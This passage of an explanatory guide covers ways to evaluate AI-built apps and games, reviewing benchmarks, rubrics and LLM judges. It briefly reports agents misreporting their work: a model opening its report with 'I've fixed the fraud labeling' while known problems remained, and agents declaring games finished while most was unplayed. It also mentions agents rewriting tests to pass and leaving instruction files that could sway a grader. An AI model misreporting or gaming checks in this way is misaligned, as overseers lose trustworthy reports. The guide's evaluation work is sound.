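So far a person has written or at least edited the workflows. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives most of that work to an agent that explores a page and writes tests for what it finds. The agent first summarises a sample page and proposes a few basic tests. It runs these tests, opening menus and panels along the way, and adds each new element to a list. If no test uses an element on the list, the agent has to write one that does. A last step merges nearly identical tests.

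The resulting benchmark has 219 tasks and about 3,000 tests. The tests cover 97.2% of the required elements, compared with 30.7% for free-form requests from an earlier benchmark. An element counts as covered if any test uses or checks it, even if the test checks the wrong thing.

A browser agent runs these tests. For each of three builder models, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 82 to 86 of 100 samples. When Tsai and colleagues raised the agent's limit from 5 actions to 15, agreement rose from 80.0% to 86.7% and timeouts disappeared. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the agent failed to find the right element on the page.

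Exploration suits WebUIProof because the sample page becomes the specification that other models must follow. But the club's evaluator would be exploring the delivered app itself. If the app has no way to cancel a booking, the agent won't write a test for cancelling. If it shows payments in the wrong order, the agent may record that order as correct. The evaluator can still use exploration to find screens that her workflows never reach, as long as she takes the expected results from her criteria.

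The alternative is to have the agent write its checks from the request. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 100 apps from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions. Each tester agent saw only the instruction for an app, wrote its own checklist, and carried it out in a browser. Human annotators also wrote 1,750 checks for these apps and found that 448 of the checks failed.

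No agent's checklist covered more than 66% of the human checks. The agents covered roughly 80% of the checks on main features but only about half of those on rules and limits, such as the rule that two people can't reserve the same meeting room at overlapping times. Such rules and limits correspond to the club's implied criteria.

The agents then missed most of the defects. GPT-5.1 did best, but it found only 33.3% of them, and only 25.8% of the defects it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 26.4%. Some agents mistook slow-loading pages for broken ones. They also tended to pass a check when they saw no clear evidence either way.

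These results aren't directly comparable with the much better-looking 86% agreement in Vibe Code Bench, because the two figures measure different things. A tester that passed every check in WebTestBench without opening the app would agree with the annotators 74% of the time while finding no defects. Evaluators should therefore compare browser agents by the share of known defects each one finds.

The agents did much better when given the human checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score rose from 21.9% to 49.2%, the best result in this setting. It still found only 47.4% of the defects, but 61.0% of the defects it reported were now real. GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the defects, but fewer than half of its reports were correct. Both models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

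For the club, the best use of the evaluator's time is writing the checklist. She should repeat reported failures by hand, as with her hidden tests, and also try the most important items that the testing agent passed, since a double booking it misses won't appear in its list of faults. Kong and colleagues left games out of their benchmark because the screen changes faster than such agents can follow.

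## Playtesting games

Suppose the tennis club also asks for "a little tennis game for our website that the juniors can play." The evaluator opens the agent's game in a browser and sees a court, a racket that follows the mouse and a ball that crosses the net. After playing for five minutes, she finds that balls landing outside the lines still win points and that the match never ends. In another version everything works, but the juniors get bored after two rallies.

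She needs different evidence for each of these faults. The out-of-court rule is part of the game's mechanics, the rules for how it responds to a player, which a program can often check. The missing end is a gap in the content, which she can find only by playing far enough. To learn whether the juniors enjoy the game, she has to ask them. Many game benchmarks combine several of these in one score, so a game that scores 60% could be broken, unfinished or just ugly.

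### Demonstrations supplied by the builder

A tester who has never seen a game before may not get past its first level. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring the agent that built the game to show how to play it. Agents were given 140 written requests to build two-dimensional games, from platformers to card games, in the free game engine Godot. With each game, the agent had to submit one to ten demonstrations, which are timed lists of key presses and mouse actions lasting up to 20 seconds.

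The grader first launches the game. It then replays each demonstration in a fresh copy, records the screen and passes two frames per second to a language model, which scores them against a hidden rubric. Luo and colleagues sum up the rubric's four categories as questions about whether the requested gameplay works, whether there is enough content, whether players can read what is happening, and whether the game looks coherent. If M, D, V and A are the scores for these categories, the total is

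Score = B × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

B is 0 if the game doesn't launch or has no usable demonstration, and 1 otherwise.

Most of the stronger agents produced games that launched, but the best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged only 41.46%, with 55.34% for mechanics, 39.48% for content and 36.86% for art. A successful launch is therefore weak evidence that the game satisfies the request.

More than 41% of the requested features may have worked, because the score also depends on how a game looks. In a sample rubric for a tactical battle game, a mechanic that works but uses only plain shapes earns at most half marks, even under "Core Mechanics". A tennis game that worked but looked plain would lose points in every category. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often ignored the instructions for demonstrations, so a client might have found some of its games playable despite its 2.15% average.

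Demonstrations can also make a game look better than it is, because the builder chooses what to show and may start from a prepared state such as a late level. A demonstration that starts just before the tennis game's victory screen would show that the screen exists, but not that a player can reach it. The evaluator should ask for at least one demonstration that runs from the title screen to the end of a match.

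She could also let a browser agent explore the game without help from the builder, as Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) do in a benchmark of browser games. Luo and colleagues object that the score then depends partly on how well the evaluator's agent explores.

### Why video misses broken rules

A judge that watches gameplay has to infer the rules from the picture. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with checks that read the game's internal state. Its 247 tasks come from 41 working Godot games. Builders have to label the player, the hazards, the score and so on in a standard way, so that the grader's program can operate any of the games. To test spikes, the program moves the player onto them and checks that the player loses health or dies.

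A judge watching video can't easily tell whether the spikes are hurting the player without also watching the health bar. In the tennis game, a ball that lands just outside the line looks almost the same as one that lands just inside, and the score changes either way. A judge that sees only two frames per second may miss the bounce.

To find out how much this matters, people labelled 1,200 behaviours in 100 games built by agents. They found 452 correct and 748 defective.

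| | Executable checks | Video judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviours accepted | 90.93% | 81.41% |
| Defects caught | 94.25% | 75.40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.59% | 78.41% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows, so a judge can't score well by giving every behaviour the same verdict. A judge that rejected every behaviour here would be right 62% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The video judge missed about 184 defects, and the executable checks missed 43.

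Video is better suited to judging appearance. A model's visual scores for 200 clips had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

The grader also runs each game for the same length of time without pressing anything, and gives no credit for a goal that the game reaches anyway. The club's evaluator can run the same check by starting a match and leaving the mouse alone, in which case the computer should win every point.

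The executable checks also have a weakness, which is that some of them replay inputs recorded in the original game, with the original timing. When Claude Opus 5 built games from a short brief, it scored 81 out of 100 for playability, which relies on the builder's own demonstrations, but only 28 for mechanics, which relies partly on the replayed inputs. Many of its mechanics may have been wrong. But at least one brief leaves the course layout and movement speed to the builder, and a character that runs slightly slower than the original will miss a jump timed for the original speed. To that extent, the test is unfair in the same way as one that requires a button labelled "Reserve".

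### Playing past the opening

*GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to organise a long list of criteria for a game. In this benchmark, agents play 100 open-source games and rebuild them without seeing their code. Each game has about a hundred criteria, such as whether a wooden beam falls when a player knocks out the pillar below it. A typical game has eight scenarios for demonstrating these criteria. Each scenario gives a starting state, the inputs to make, the outcomes to wait for and a limit on time and retries.

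One scenario can cover many criteria. In a clone of Angry Birds, a single shot that topples a structure shows how the launch works, whether unsupported pieces fall and whether the wood splinters. To test whether the scenarios were feasible, GPT-6.1 Sol followed them in the original games and earned full marks on every criterion.

The same method works without an original to copy. For the club's game, the evaluator might write these:

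| Scenario | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Start a match, return three balls and let the fourth go past | The racket hits the ball, and a missed ball loses the point |
| Hit a ball beyond the far line | The opponent gets the point |
| Start at match point and win it | The match ends, and a new one starts from zero |
| Touch nothing for a whole match | The opponent wins |
| Play one full match from the title screen | A player can reach the end without a prepared state |

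The last two rows take longest, but an evaluator who skips them will probably overestimate the game. In GameRecreationBench, the scenario that begins right after launch covers less than a third of a typical game's criteria. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring system at 55.12 points out of 100, earned 69.9% of the available points in these opening scenarios and 45.7% in the rest. For every system, most of the lost points came from behaviour that was missing from the rebuilt game.

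The agents that built the games had hardly seen the later parts of the originals themselves. The four leading systems encountered at most a quarter of the originals' gameplay, though they rebuilt about 90% of what they encountered. In 691 of 700 runs, the agent declared its game finished while most of the original was still unplayed.

A video judge scored these recordings too. When a second model rescored 70 of the games, it gave the same mark on 90.0% of criteria and ranked the systems in the same order, although its scores averaged 6.4 points higher. This agreement supports comparisons between systems, but both models could have overlooked the same broken rules. The video judge in SWE-Game often missed broken rules.

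Content also falls short when agents work from a written brief. For *GameXpert-Bench*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each build 97 browser games, and scored required behaviour separately from extra mechanics, levels and interactions. The averages were 77.5 out of 100 for required behaviour and 46.1 for extras. But the researchers compiled both lists after collecting what all the models had built, so a model could score low on extras partly because it didn't think of the same additions as the others. A tennis game without a tournament mode is still complete if the club never asked for one.

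The grader in that study inspected the code and then tried to trigger each behaviour in the running game. In 5.3% of 43,081 checks, the behaviour was present in the code but failed or only partly worked in play. More than half of these cases were crashes or loading failures.

### Whether good looks predict working rules

In *GameReplica*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to copy 25 small web games, each at five levels of difficulty, using only screenshots and inputs. Every model scored highest on appearance and lowest on the list of rules it had worked out. In GameCraft-Bench, however, art was the weakest category for the best agents, and in GameRecreationBench, appearance was one of the two weakest areas for every system.

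These results conflict less than they seem to, because the standards differ. According to Lu and colleagues, GameReplica compares pairs of still screenshots. Their own benchmark compares moving footage, and 48 of its 100 games are in 3D. GameCraft-Bench's standard is art that looks ready to publish. So the evaluator can't infer much about the rules of the club's game from how good it looks.

### Turning players' votes into scores

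A game can pass all of these checks and still be dull, and Luo and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't measure fun. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people play the games, on a public website. Four AI systems built the games from 108 detailed requests. A participant plays two games made from the same request, without knowing which system built which, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad".

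The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns such votes into a scale. It gives each competitor *a* a strength β_a and assumes that

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b))

Each competitor's chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength between the two, and equally strong competitors each win half the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Bai and colleagues count a tie or a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side.

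Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each build a tennis game for the club. In 30 votes between A and B, A wins 18, B wins 8 and 4 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 20 out of 30. B also scores 20 out of 30 against C. Nobody has compared A with C.

Since A beats B two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1 and the difference in strength is ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference between B and C is the same, so A is ahead of C by about 1.39. The formula predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time.

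The published score is each competitor's average predicted win rate against the others. For A this is (66.7 + 80) / 2 = 73.3, while B gets 50 and C gets 26.7. A's raw win rate is lower, at 66.7%, because A was never matched against C, the weakest game.

The prediction assumes that one scale can describe everyone's taste. If the younger juniors love C and the older ones can't stand it, the model gives C a middling score that fits neither group. Thirty votes is also a very small sample. A won 20 of the 30 against B, but its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%.

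The score also measures only relative preference. If every voter answered "both bad" to every pair, all three games would score 50, the same as if every voter had loved them all equally. An evaluator deciding whether to accept a game should look at the "both bad" votes separately.

### How far tests, agent playtests and players agree

Bai and colleagues evaluated the games in two other ways. For the functional tests, they fixed a list of requirements before seeing any game, then wrote new test code for each game. For example, an attack may be required to begin with a wind-up of a set length. One game may store that length as a number, while in another the test has to measure the time between the key press and the blow. The test writers may add code that reveals the game's state, but they can't change its rules, and the expected values must come from the request.

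For the agent playtests, a planner reads the request and lists moments every player should encounter, such as entering the main scene or seeing the results. Another agent plays the game and records short clips of these moments. A judge then rates playability on a five-point scale, considering whether actions get a clear response and whether the player knows what to do next. It also rates the 3D presentation by comparing the clips with clips from four reference games.

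The judge seems to distinguish a game's response to actions from its presentation. Only the response score fell when the researchers removed a game's hit effects, and only the presentation score fell when they repainted the scenery in one flat colour.

| System | Functional tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Players' votes (Bradley–Terry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
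| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 were level on the functional tests, but players strongly preferred GPT-6 Astra's games. The agent playtests came closer to players' preferences, with the two GPT models scoring about the same and both above the other two models. But Kimi K3 scored well above GLM-5.3 in the playtests, while players slightly preferred GLM-5.3. Bai and colleagues suggest this mismatch arose because the judge saw only short silent clips, whereas people played whole sessions.

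The reversal between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may also be due to chance. The findings are preliminary, and the paper gives neither the number of votes nor a margin of error for the players' scores. The gap between these two models and the GPT models is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues attribute that gap to how the agents tested their work. The two GPT models spent about 90% of their debugging on full builds and live browser checks, compared with roughly 35% for the other two, which relied more on checks that don't display the game. This explanation is plausible, but with four systems it is hard to separate the effect of testing from that of other differences, including the software each model ran in.

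GameXpert-Bench reports a correlation of 0.898 across 15 models between automated scores for function and human scores for experience and looks. This is consistent with the results above, because the models ranged from weak to very strong, and a correlation across such a range is little help in comparing two that are close together. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered slightly more of the required behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (81.6 against 79.6), but people rated its games as worse to play (57.6 against 63.2). Functional tests can therefore identify games that nobody could enjoy, but they can't reliably predict which of two working games people will prefer.

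### What automated players get wrong

An automated player can miss what confuses a beginner because it knows too much about the game. In GameRecreationBench, the agent that demonstrates a game may read its source code to find the controls. This makes sense when the aim is to find out whether a behaviour exists. But if the tennis game has no instructions explaining that the space bar serves, such an agent will still be able to serve, while a nine-year-old won't know how.

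In 3D GameDev Arena, the playing agent reached only 37% of the recorded moments by ordinary play. It reached the rest using added code that could read or set the game's state. Counting only the moments reached by ordinary play hardly changed the playability scores, so the added code didn't distort them. But a good score for an assisted moment doesn't show that a player could have reached it.

A weak automated player causes working games to be marked as failures. A browser agent that is too slow to return a serve may report that the game is impossible, and even fifty losses may only show that the agent plays badly. One recorded win is enough to prove that the game can be won.

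Controlling the clock removes much of this problem. Chen, Hong and colleagues do this in the part of GameXpert-Bench where agents repair broken games. They advance the game in fixed steps, send each input at an exact moment and read the resulting state. The club's evaluator could do the same to place the racket in the ball's path and confirm that the ball comes back. She could also script a simple player and vary its reaction time. If it loses every match with a quarter-second delay, roughly a person's reaction time, the game is probably too hard for children.

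That test can only support a "probably", because children also anticipate, learn and lose interest. She still needs people to judge the difficulty, enjoyment and feel of the controls, and they should be the club's juniors, whom the game is for, rather than adults voting on a website. She also needs people to check the sound, since GameCraft-Bench doesn't score it and the clips in 3D GameDev Arena are silent.

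A handful of juniors is enough to start with. She gives them the game without instructions, says nothing while they play, and writes down where they get stuck and when they stop. Each child can be a beginner only once, so it makes sense to fix the rules and the missing ending first. If two of five never discover how to serve, the game needs a clearer start even if it has passed every hidden test. If they all finish a match and ask for another, she has learned that they want to keep playing, which none of the automated scores could measure.

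## Grading with rubrics and LLM judges

The juniors can tell the evaluator whether the tennis game is fun, and the manager could give an opinion of the booking app, but they won't do it for every version the agent delivers. For qualities that take judgement, the evaluator can write a rubric and have an LLM judge check each item.

Most of her twenty criteria don't need an LLM judge, because hidden tests can check things like whether the app double-books a court. A judge is more useful for checking whether a member can tell why the app refused a booking. One app might show a message that somebody else has the court, another might grey out the hour and name the junior session that occupies it, and a third might offer the next free hour. All three are fine, but she would struggle to write a script that accepts them all and still rejects "Error 409".

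*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests can miss. In its refactoring tasks, an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time. The share of attempts that met all the required rubric items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, largely because agents left duplicated or obsolete code behind. Overly demanding rubrics could also produce such a gap, so three experts audited every task, and the researchers removed any rubric item that at least two of the experts called invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

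### Writing an item that two people would grade alike

Suppose the evaluator's first draft reads, "The payment page is clear and useful to the manager." Two careful graders could disagree about it all afternoon. It asks about two qualities at once and doesn't tell the grader what to look at. A repaired version might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Using only the payment view, the manager can tell which of ten test members have paid |
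| Severity | Critical, because the club asked for this |
| Set-up | Seven of the ten have paid |
| Grading notes | Any layout passes, including a plain list of those who have paid. Fail the item if the manager has to open members' records one by one, or if the view is wrong about anyone |
| Evidence | A screenshot, and the seven names as the grader read them |

The rubric item no longer uses the word "useful." If the manager also wants to send reminders from that page, that needs a separate item, and something in the request must support it.

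*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample item in which a user asks for software to send a success code even when it fails to process an incoming message, so that partners stop resending it. The agent must either keep the failed message from being lost or warn the user about the loss. The grading notes list three acceptable designs and include the instruction "Judge the outcome, not the route," so that the grader doesn't reject good solutions the evaluator didn't imagine.

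Some items can't be graded as written. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the items they had collected from other benchmarks as ambiguous or unverifiable. One problem was a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check it against.

Items about how the agent worked need observable facts too. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) uses events that a judge can find in the log, such as the agent creating a file of colours and fonts before building the page components. The evaluator could replace "the agent tested its work properly" with "after its last code change, the agent booked a court in a browser".

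It also helps if the rubric's writer knows the setting. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared rubrics a model wrote when it could explore the existing code with rubrics it wrote from the problem statement alone. The second kind contained vague items such as "touches the right code path", which wrong solutions could satisfy. When researchers used the rubrics to pick the best of sixteen solutions, the vaguer rubrics did worse by 4.0 points on one model's solutions and 1.4 on another's. The club has no code before the agent starts, and the evaluator shouldn't fit her rubric items to the delivered app, but she can still get specific details from the club's price list and member spreadsheet.

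Finally, she should phrase items so that "yes" always means the agent did well. Some items in SWE Atlas describe unwanted behaviour, so the judge answers "yes" when the agent has done something wrong, and a program later reverses the result. A person grading by hand could easily score these items backwards.

### sudo L7

sudo L7, which the company Surge AI launched in October 2026, applies items of this kind to 60 tasks by experienced engineers, 38 of them in companies' private code. The requests are as loose as real ones, for example "Make this faster". The agent never sees the 1,287 criteria, of which a typical task has 22. Heiner and colleagues rate 374 of them as "crux" or "critical", and an attempt passes only if it meets all of these for its task. More than half of the 374 don't concern whether the code works. Most of those ask whether the agent checked its work, questioned a false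 assumption or reported truthfully what it had done.

The grader is itself an agent, running GPT-6 Sol. Its evidence includes:

- the record of the agent's session and every change to the code
- notes by the task's author, with facts about the project and references to files and lines
- in 44 tasks, the output of automatic checks, usually the project's own tests
- in 17 tasks, a browser in which it can open the running app

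The grader can run the code. For each criterion, it returns pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence. It considers test output when reaching these verdicts but never uses it as a score. Because it also sees the agent's changes, it can notice if the agent has rewritten a test to make it pass. The grader doesn't see each criterion's severity, so it can't be more lenient on one because failing it would fail the whole attempt.

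On the leaderboard of 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a pass rate of 52.2%, while Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% of the time and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and an older Claude model scored between 31% and 34%, and none of the other 13 models scored above 18.9%. With only 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error between 7 and 13 points, so the order of the top three may be due to chance, but their lead over the last 13 is not. The pass rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday work, because every task starts from a point where a leading model had failed.

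Rubrics can catch faults that tests miss. In one case, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between organisations. Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed, as did four browser tests. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the code that did it. The project now had two systems for splitting donations, which no test of the new feature would reveal. The rubric checked whether the agent pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed.

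In the other case, the user wanted trustworthy fraud labels in a training dataset. Opus 5.5 repaired more than Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when it had identified problems that remained. Sonnet fixed one real bug, added checks that expose the other problems, and reported what it couldn't fix without the actual data. This grading is defensible, although a client who intends to check everything anyway might have preferred Opus's work. Setting severities always involves a choice like this, so the evaluator should get the club to agree to her severities.

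Heiner and colleagues also tested the graders. Two engineers separately graded 293 items. The second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of them, and three candidate models agreed with the first on 85% to 86%. However, GPT-6 Sol, the grader that sudo L7 uses, was not among the three. Whenever the three models all agreed, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which probably raised all of these figures. Agreement on individual items also didn't guarantee agreement on whole attempts. When asked which of two attempts was better, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the first engineer on only 9 of 15 pairs, while the second engineer agreed on 14.

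### Cohen's kappa

An agreement of 85% can be impressive or nearly worthless, depending on how often the graders would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned grades at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

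Suppose the club's evaluator and an LLM judge both grade 100 items, with these invented results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Evaluator fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

They agree on 86 items, so p_o = 0.86. By chance they would both pass an item with probability 0.80 × 0.82 and both fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.18, which gives p_e = 0.692. Kappa is therefore 0.168 / 0.308, or about 0.55.

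A judge that passed every item would agree with her on 80 of them and have a kappa of 0. If she and the judge had each passed half the items, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. She should count missed faults separately, because neither agreement nor kappa shows that the judge missed 8 of the 20 faults she found.

### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

Claims that a judge is "reliable" or "consistent" can refer to any of these, and a high figure for one is weak evidence of a high figure for the others.

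Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge gives the same grades when asked again. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 items (kappa = 0.983). Its grades therefore had almost no random variation, but they could still be wrong, since the test measured only consistency.

Agreement between different judges was lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with a kappa of 0.746, and the two pairings with GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.837 and 0.739. This agreement is good, but some apps would still get a different grade from a different judge. The figures also don't show which judge is right, and judges trained on similar data may well make some of the same mistakes.

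An evaluator mostly cares whether an LLM judge agrees with people. On 200 gradings in SWE Atlas, three models had kappas of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 with human graders. *SLR-Eval* makes such numbers easier to interpret by also reporting how often two people agreed with each other. They graded the same 852 items and agreed on 89.6% of them (κ = 0.75). A single verdict from an LLM judge agreed with one of these people 89.9% of the time on average (κ = 0.74), about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

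This is encouraging, but SLR-Eval grades reviews of design proposals, not finished software. Its agents list each proposal's weaknesses, and its judges compare that list with the points the project's own experts raised. Comparing two texts is easier than checking whether an app saves its bookings.

### Evidence that judges are less reliable

RuVerBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, comes closer to that job. Its coding part has 843 cases, each with the log of an agent's session, one rubric item and a human label. The logs average about 49,000 tokens, and the evidence for one item can be scattered across the log. The best of 18 judges, GPT-5.4, reached a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, just below the 90.5% that people scored against the final labels. The next best judge reached 86.5% and the weakest 61.7%.

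Even the best judge therefore gets roughly one item in ten wrong, which would mean about two wrong grades on a twenty-item rubric for the club. Judges may make more errors on real rubrics, because RuVerBench excluded ambiguous items, though newer models may make fewer.

The errors followed two patterns. In the first, a judge sometimes treated partial evidence as enough. In one example, an assistant correctly refused to reveal a secret key but quoted the hidden instruction behind its refusal. The rubric item forbade revealing hidden instructions, but the judge passed the response because the refusal was correct. Similarly, a judge might see "booking cancelled" on the club's app and conclude that the court is free again. In the second pattern, judges added requirements that weren't in the item. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict in this way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude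 Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step.

LH-Bench has the worst result for judges. Three judges scored 92 runs in which agents turned Figma designs into web pages. The judges' average kappa with one another was 0.46 using eight criteria written by a language model, and 0.60 using four written by experienced engineers. Gupta and Chandwani credit the engineers' expertise, but some of the improvement may come from having fewer and broader criteria.

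On individual runs, however, the judges barely agreed with a human expert. Kappa was 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the agents' working process. This was partly because they used different criteria. The judge of the pages compared screenshots with the original design, while the expert considered how close each page was to being ready for production. There was also only one expert. The judges and the expert did agree that one of the three main systems was worse than the other two, but a comparison between systems is of little help to a club judging a single app.

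The human grades can be a problem too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three studies in which LLM judges rated code summaries, notes explaining code changes, and code readability. Each study compared the judge with the median of several people's ratings. A median is steadier than any one person's rating, so a judge measured against it tends to look better than people measured against one another.

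Readability is a good example. He et al. use a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge scored 0.28 against the median of nine students' ratings, while the students agreed with one another at only 0.23, so the judge seemed better than a person. But when they compared each student with the median of the other eight, the human score rose to 0.40. That put the judge behind the students, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

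Once the comparison was fair, people scored higher overall than LLM judges on all three benchmarks. The judges' apparent lead on code summaries that people disagreed about came from how the researchers had selected the summaries, since a person put in the judge's place led by a similar margin. Three newer models brought no consistent improvement.

SLR-Eval's main comparison still holds despite this criticism, because it compares the judge with individual people. The criticism matters most for items on which sensible people disagree, such as "the timetable is easy to read". For such items, the evaluator would do better to ask three members than to look for a more accurate judge.

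### Judges that read the code and judges that run it

A judge that only reads is cheap and needs no working copy of the software. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* tests how far this can go. First, an agent explores the project as it was before a bug fix and writes a list of items, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A judge without tools then reads the bug report and the changed lines, and marks each item as met or not. The score is the weighted share of items met:

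S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is an item's weight and sᵢ is 1 if the fix meets it and 0 otherwise. A fix that meets items of weight 3 and 2 and misses one of weight 1 scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Writing a rubric costs about $0.25 and each grading half a cent.

The study compared these scores with test results for 7,291 fixes. When one fix for a task passed the tests and another failed, the passing fix scored higher about 83% of the time. Reading also revealed that one fix, which passed every designated test, broke a way of sorting results that the tests didn't cover. That fix scored only 0.083, but mostly because of other rubric items, some of which unfairly required the original developers' approach.

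The judge's more worrying mistakes are high scores for failing fixes. Almost 18% of the failing fixes scored at least as high as the average passing one. One scored 0.943 even though it contained a badly formed line that stopped the program from loading. In another task, four fixes made the same effective change and nothing else, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

When the researchers generated a new rubric for the same task, scores varied about four times as much as when the same judge graded again with the same rubric. An evaluator who compares two builders' apps should therefore use the same rubric for both.

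The study reports several limitations. A high score is not evidence that the software builds or runs. The study tested whether the scores rank fixes correctly, but not whether the size of the gap between two scores, such as 0.6 and 0.8, is meaningful. The evidence that the rubric items are fair and complete comes only from individual cases. The study tested one combination of models on Python projects, and most of the original fixes changed only a few lines, so the results may not carry over to a whole application.

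The limits of grading by reading are clearer with web applications. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge that sees the source code and screenshots of 671 web tasks. A rubric brought its scores closer to those of people and other judges. But the judge couldn't reliably check form validation, navigation between pages, or anything that depends on earlier actions, and a screenshot shows only one state of one page.

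*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) grades quality on 11 dimensions. A judge grades seven of them from the source code. The other four require running the program: whether the code executes, whether its data is authentic, how the interface responds and how it presents information.

The club's app needs both a judge that reads the code and one that runs the app. Reading the code is a quicker and more thorough way to find out whether the app stores card numbers than clicking through pages. But a judge that only reads the code will probably pass the double-booking item if it finds a check for taken courts, even though the app still fails when two members book at the same moment. Since these studies use different tasks, they don't measure how much running the software improves a judge's grades. Still, the broken fix that scored 0.943 is reason enough to run the app before grading it.

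### Known biases and what helps

Earlier research has found that LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length, or the fact that the same model wrote it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* also cites studies in which judges changed their choice when researchers swapped the order of two programs, and changed correct verdicts after edits that didn't affect what a program did. In another part of LH-Bench, where agents made teaching videos and presentations, experts liked Codex and Gemini CLI equally, with each winning 34% of its comparisons, but the LLM judge had Gemini CLI winning 48% and Codex 33%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge put too much weight on production polish.

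Grading each app alone against a fixed rubric removes the effect of order, and the evaluator can add a note that length and polish earn no credit. Favouritism towards models from the judge's own company is harder to rule out. The grader in sudo L7 comes from OpenAI, as do two of the models it grades. Heiner and colleagues point out that Claude models took the top three places anyway. Favouritism therefore didn't decide first place, but it could still have given OpenAI's models a few points over those below them. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a judge from a different company than the builder's model.

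Combining several judges works best when they make different mistakes. In RuVerBench's coding sessions, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 20.6% on average, so a majority vote among them should remove many of those errors. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps less, and nearly all of the benefit came within three to five votes. SLR-Eval's panel of three models, each voting three times, agreed with people only about one percentage point more often than a single verdict did. He et al. also tried two systems in which several judging agents or strategies work together, and neither brought a consistent gain.

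Grading each item in a separate call makes a bigger difference. When Peng and colleagues put four or five items into one call about a coding session, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. SWE Atlas grades one item per call. sudo L7 gives its grader the whole rubric at once, but the grader can go back to the code and the log for each item.

Telling the judge to be strict is less dependable. In RuVerBench, a stricter prompt raised one weak model's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2 points.

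Judges should also have to give evidence that others can check. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) asks a judge that calls a program wrong to write a second program that prints an input on which the first one fails. Anyone can then run both programs to check the judge's claim. For the club's app, the equivalent is a list of steps that reproduces the failure. A pass is harder to prove because no single demonstration rules out every fault, but the judge can at least describe what it did and attach a screenshot. To stop the agent from influencing its own grade, sudo L7 has its grader ignore any instruction files the agent left in the project.

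As with the browser agent, the evaluator should check the judge against her own grades on twenty or thirty items before relying on it. Shi and colleagues needed this check even though people could already apply their rubric consistently. When they gave the rubric unchanged to their judge, its scores didn't match the human ones closely enough. After they spent several rounds adding details about what evidence to look for and where to draw the line between grades, the judge reached human-level agreement on several dimensions, but not all.

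Her sample should include some known failures. She already has a copy of the app that doesn't check whether a court is taken, and she can make another that leaves one member who has paid out of the payment view. If the judge passes the second copy on the payment item, she will have to grade that item herself.

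## Finding stubs, faked features and unused code

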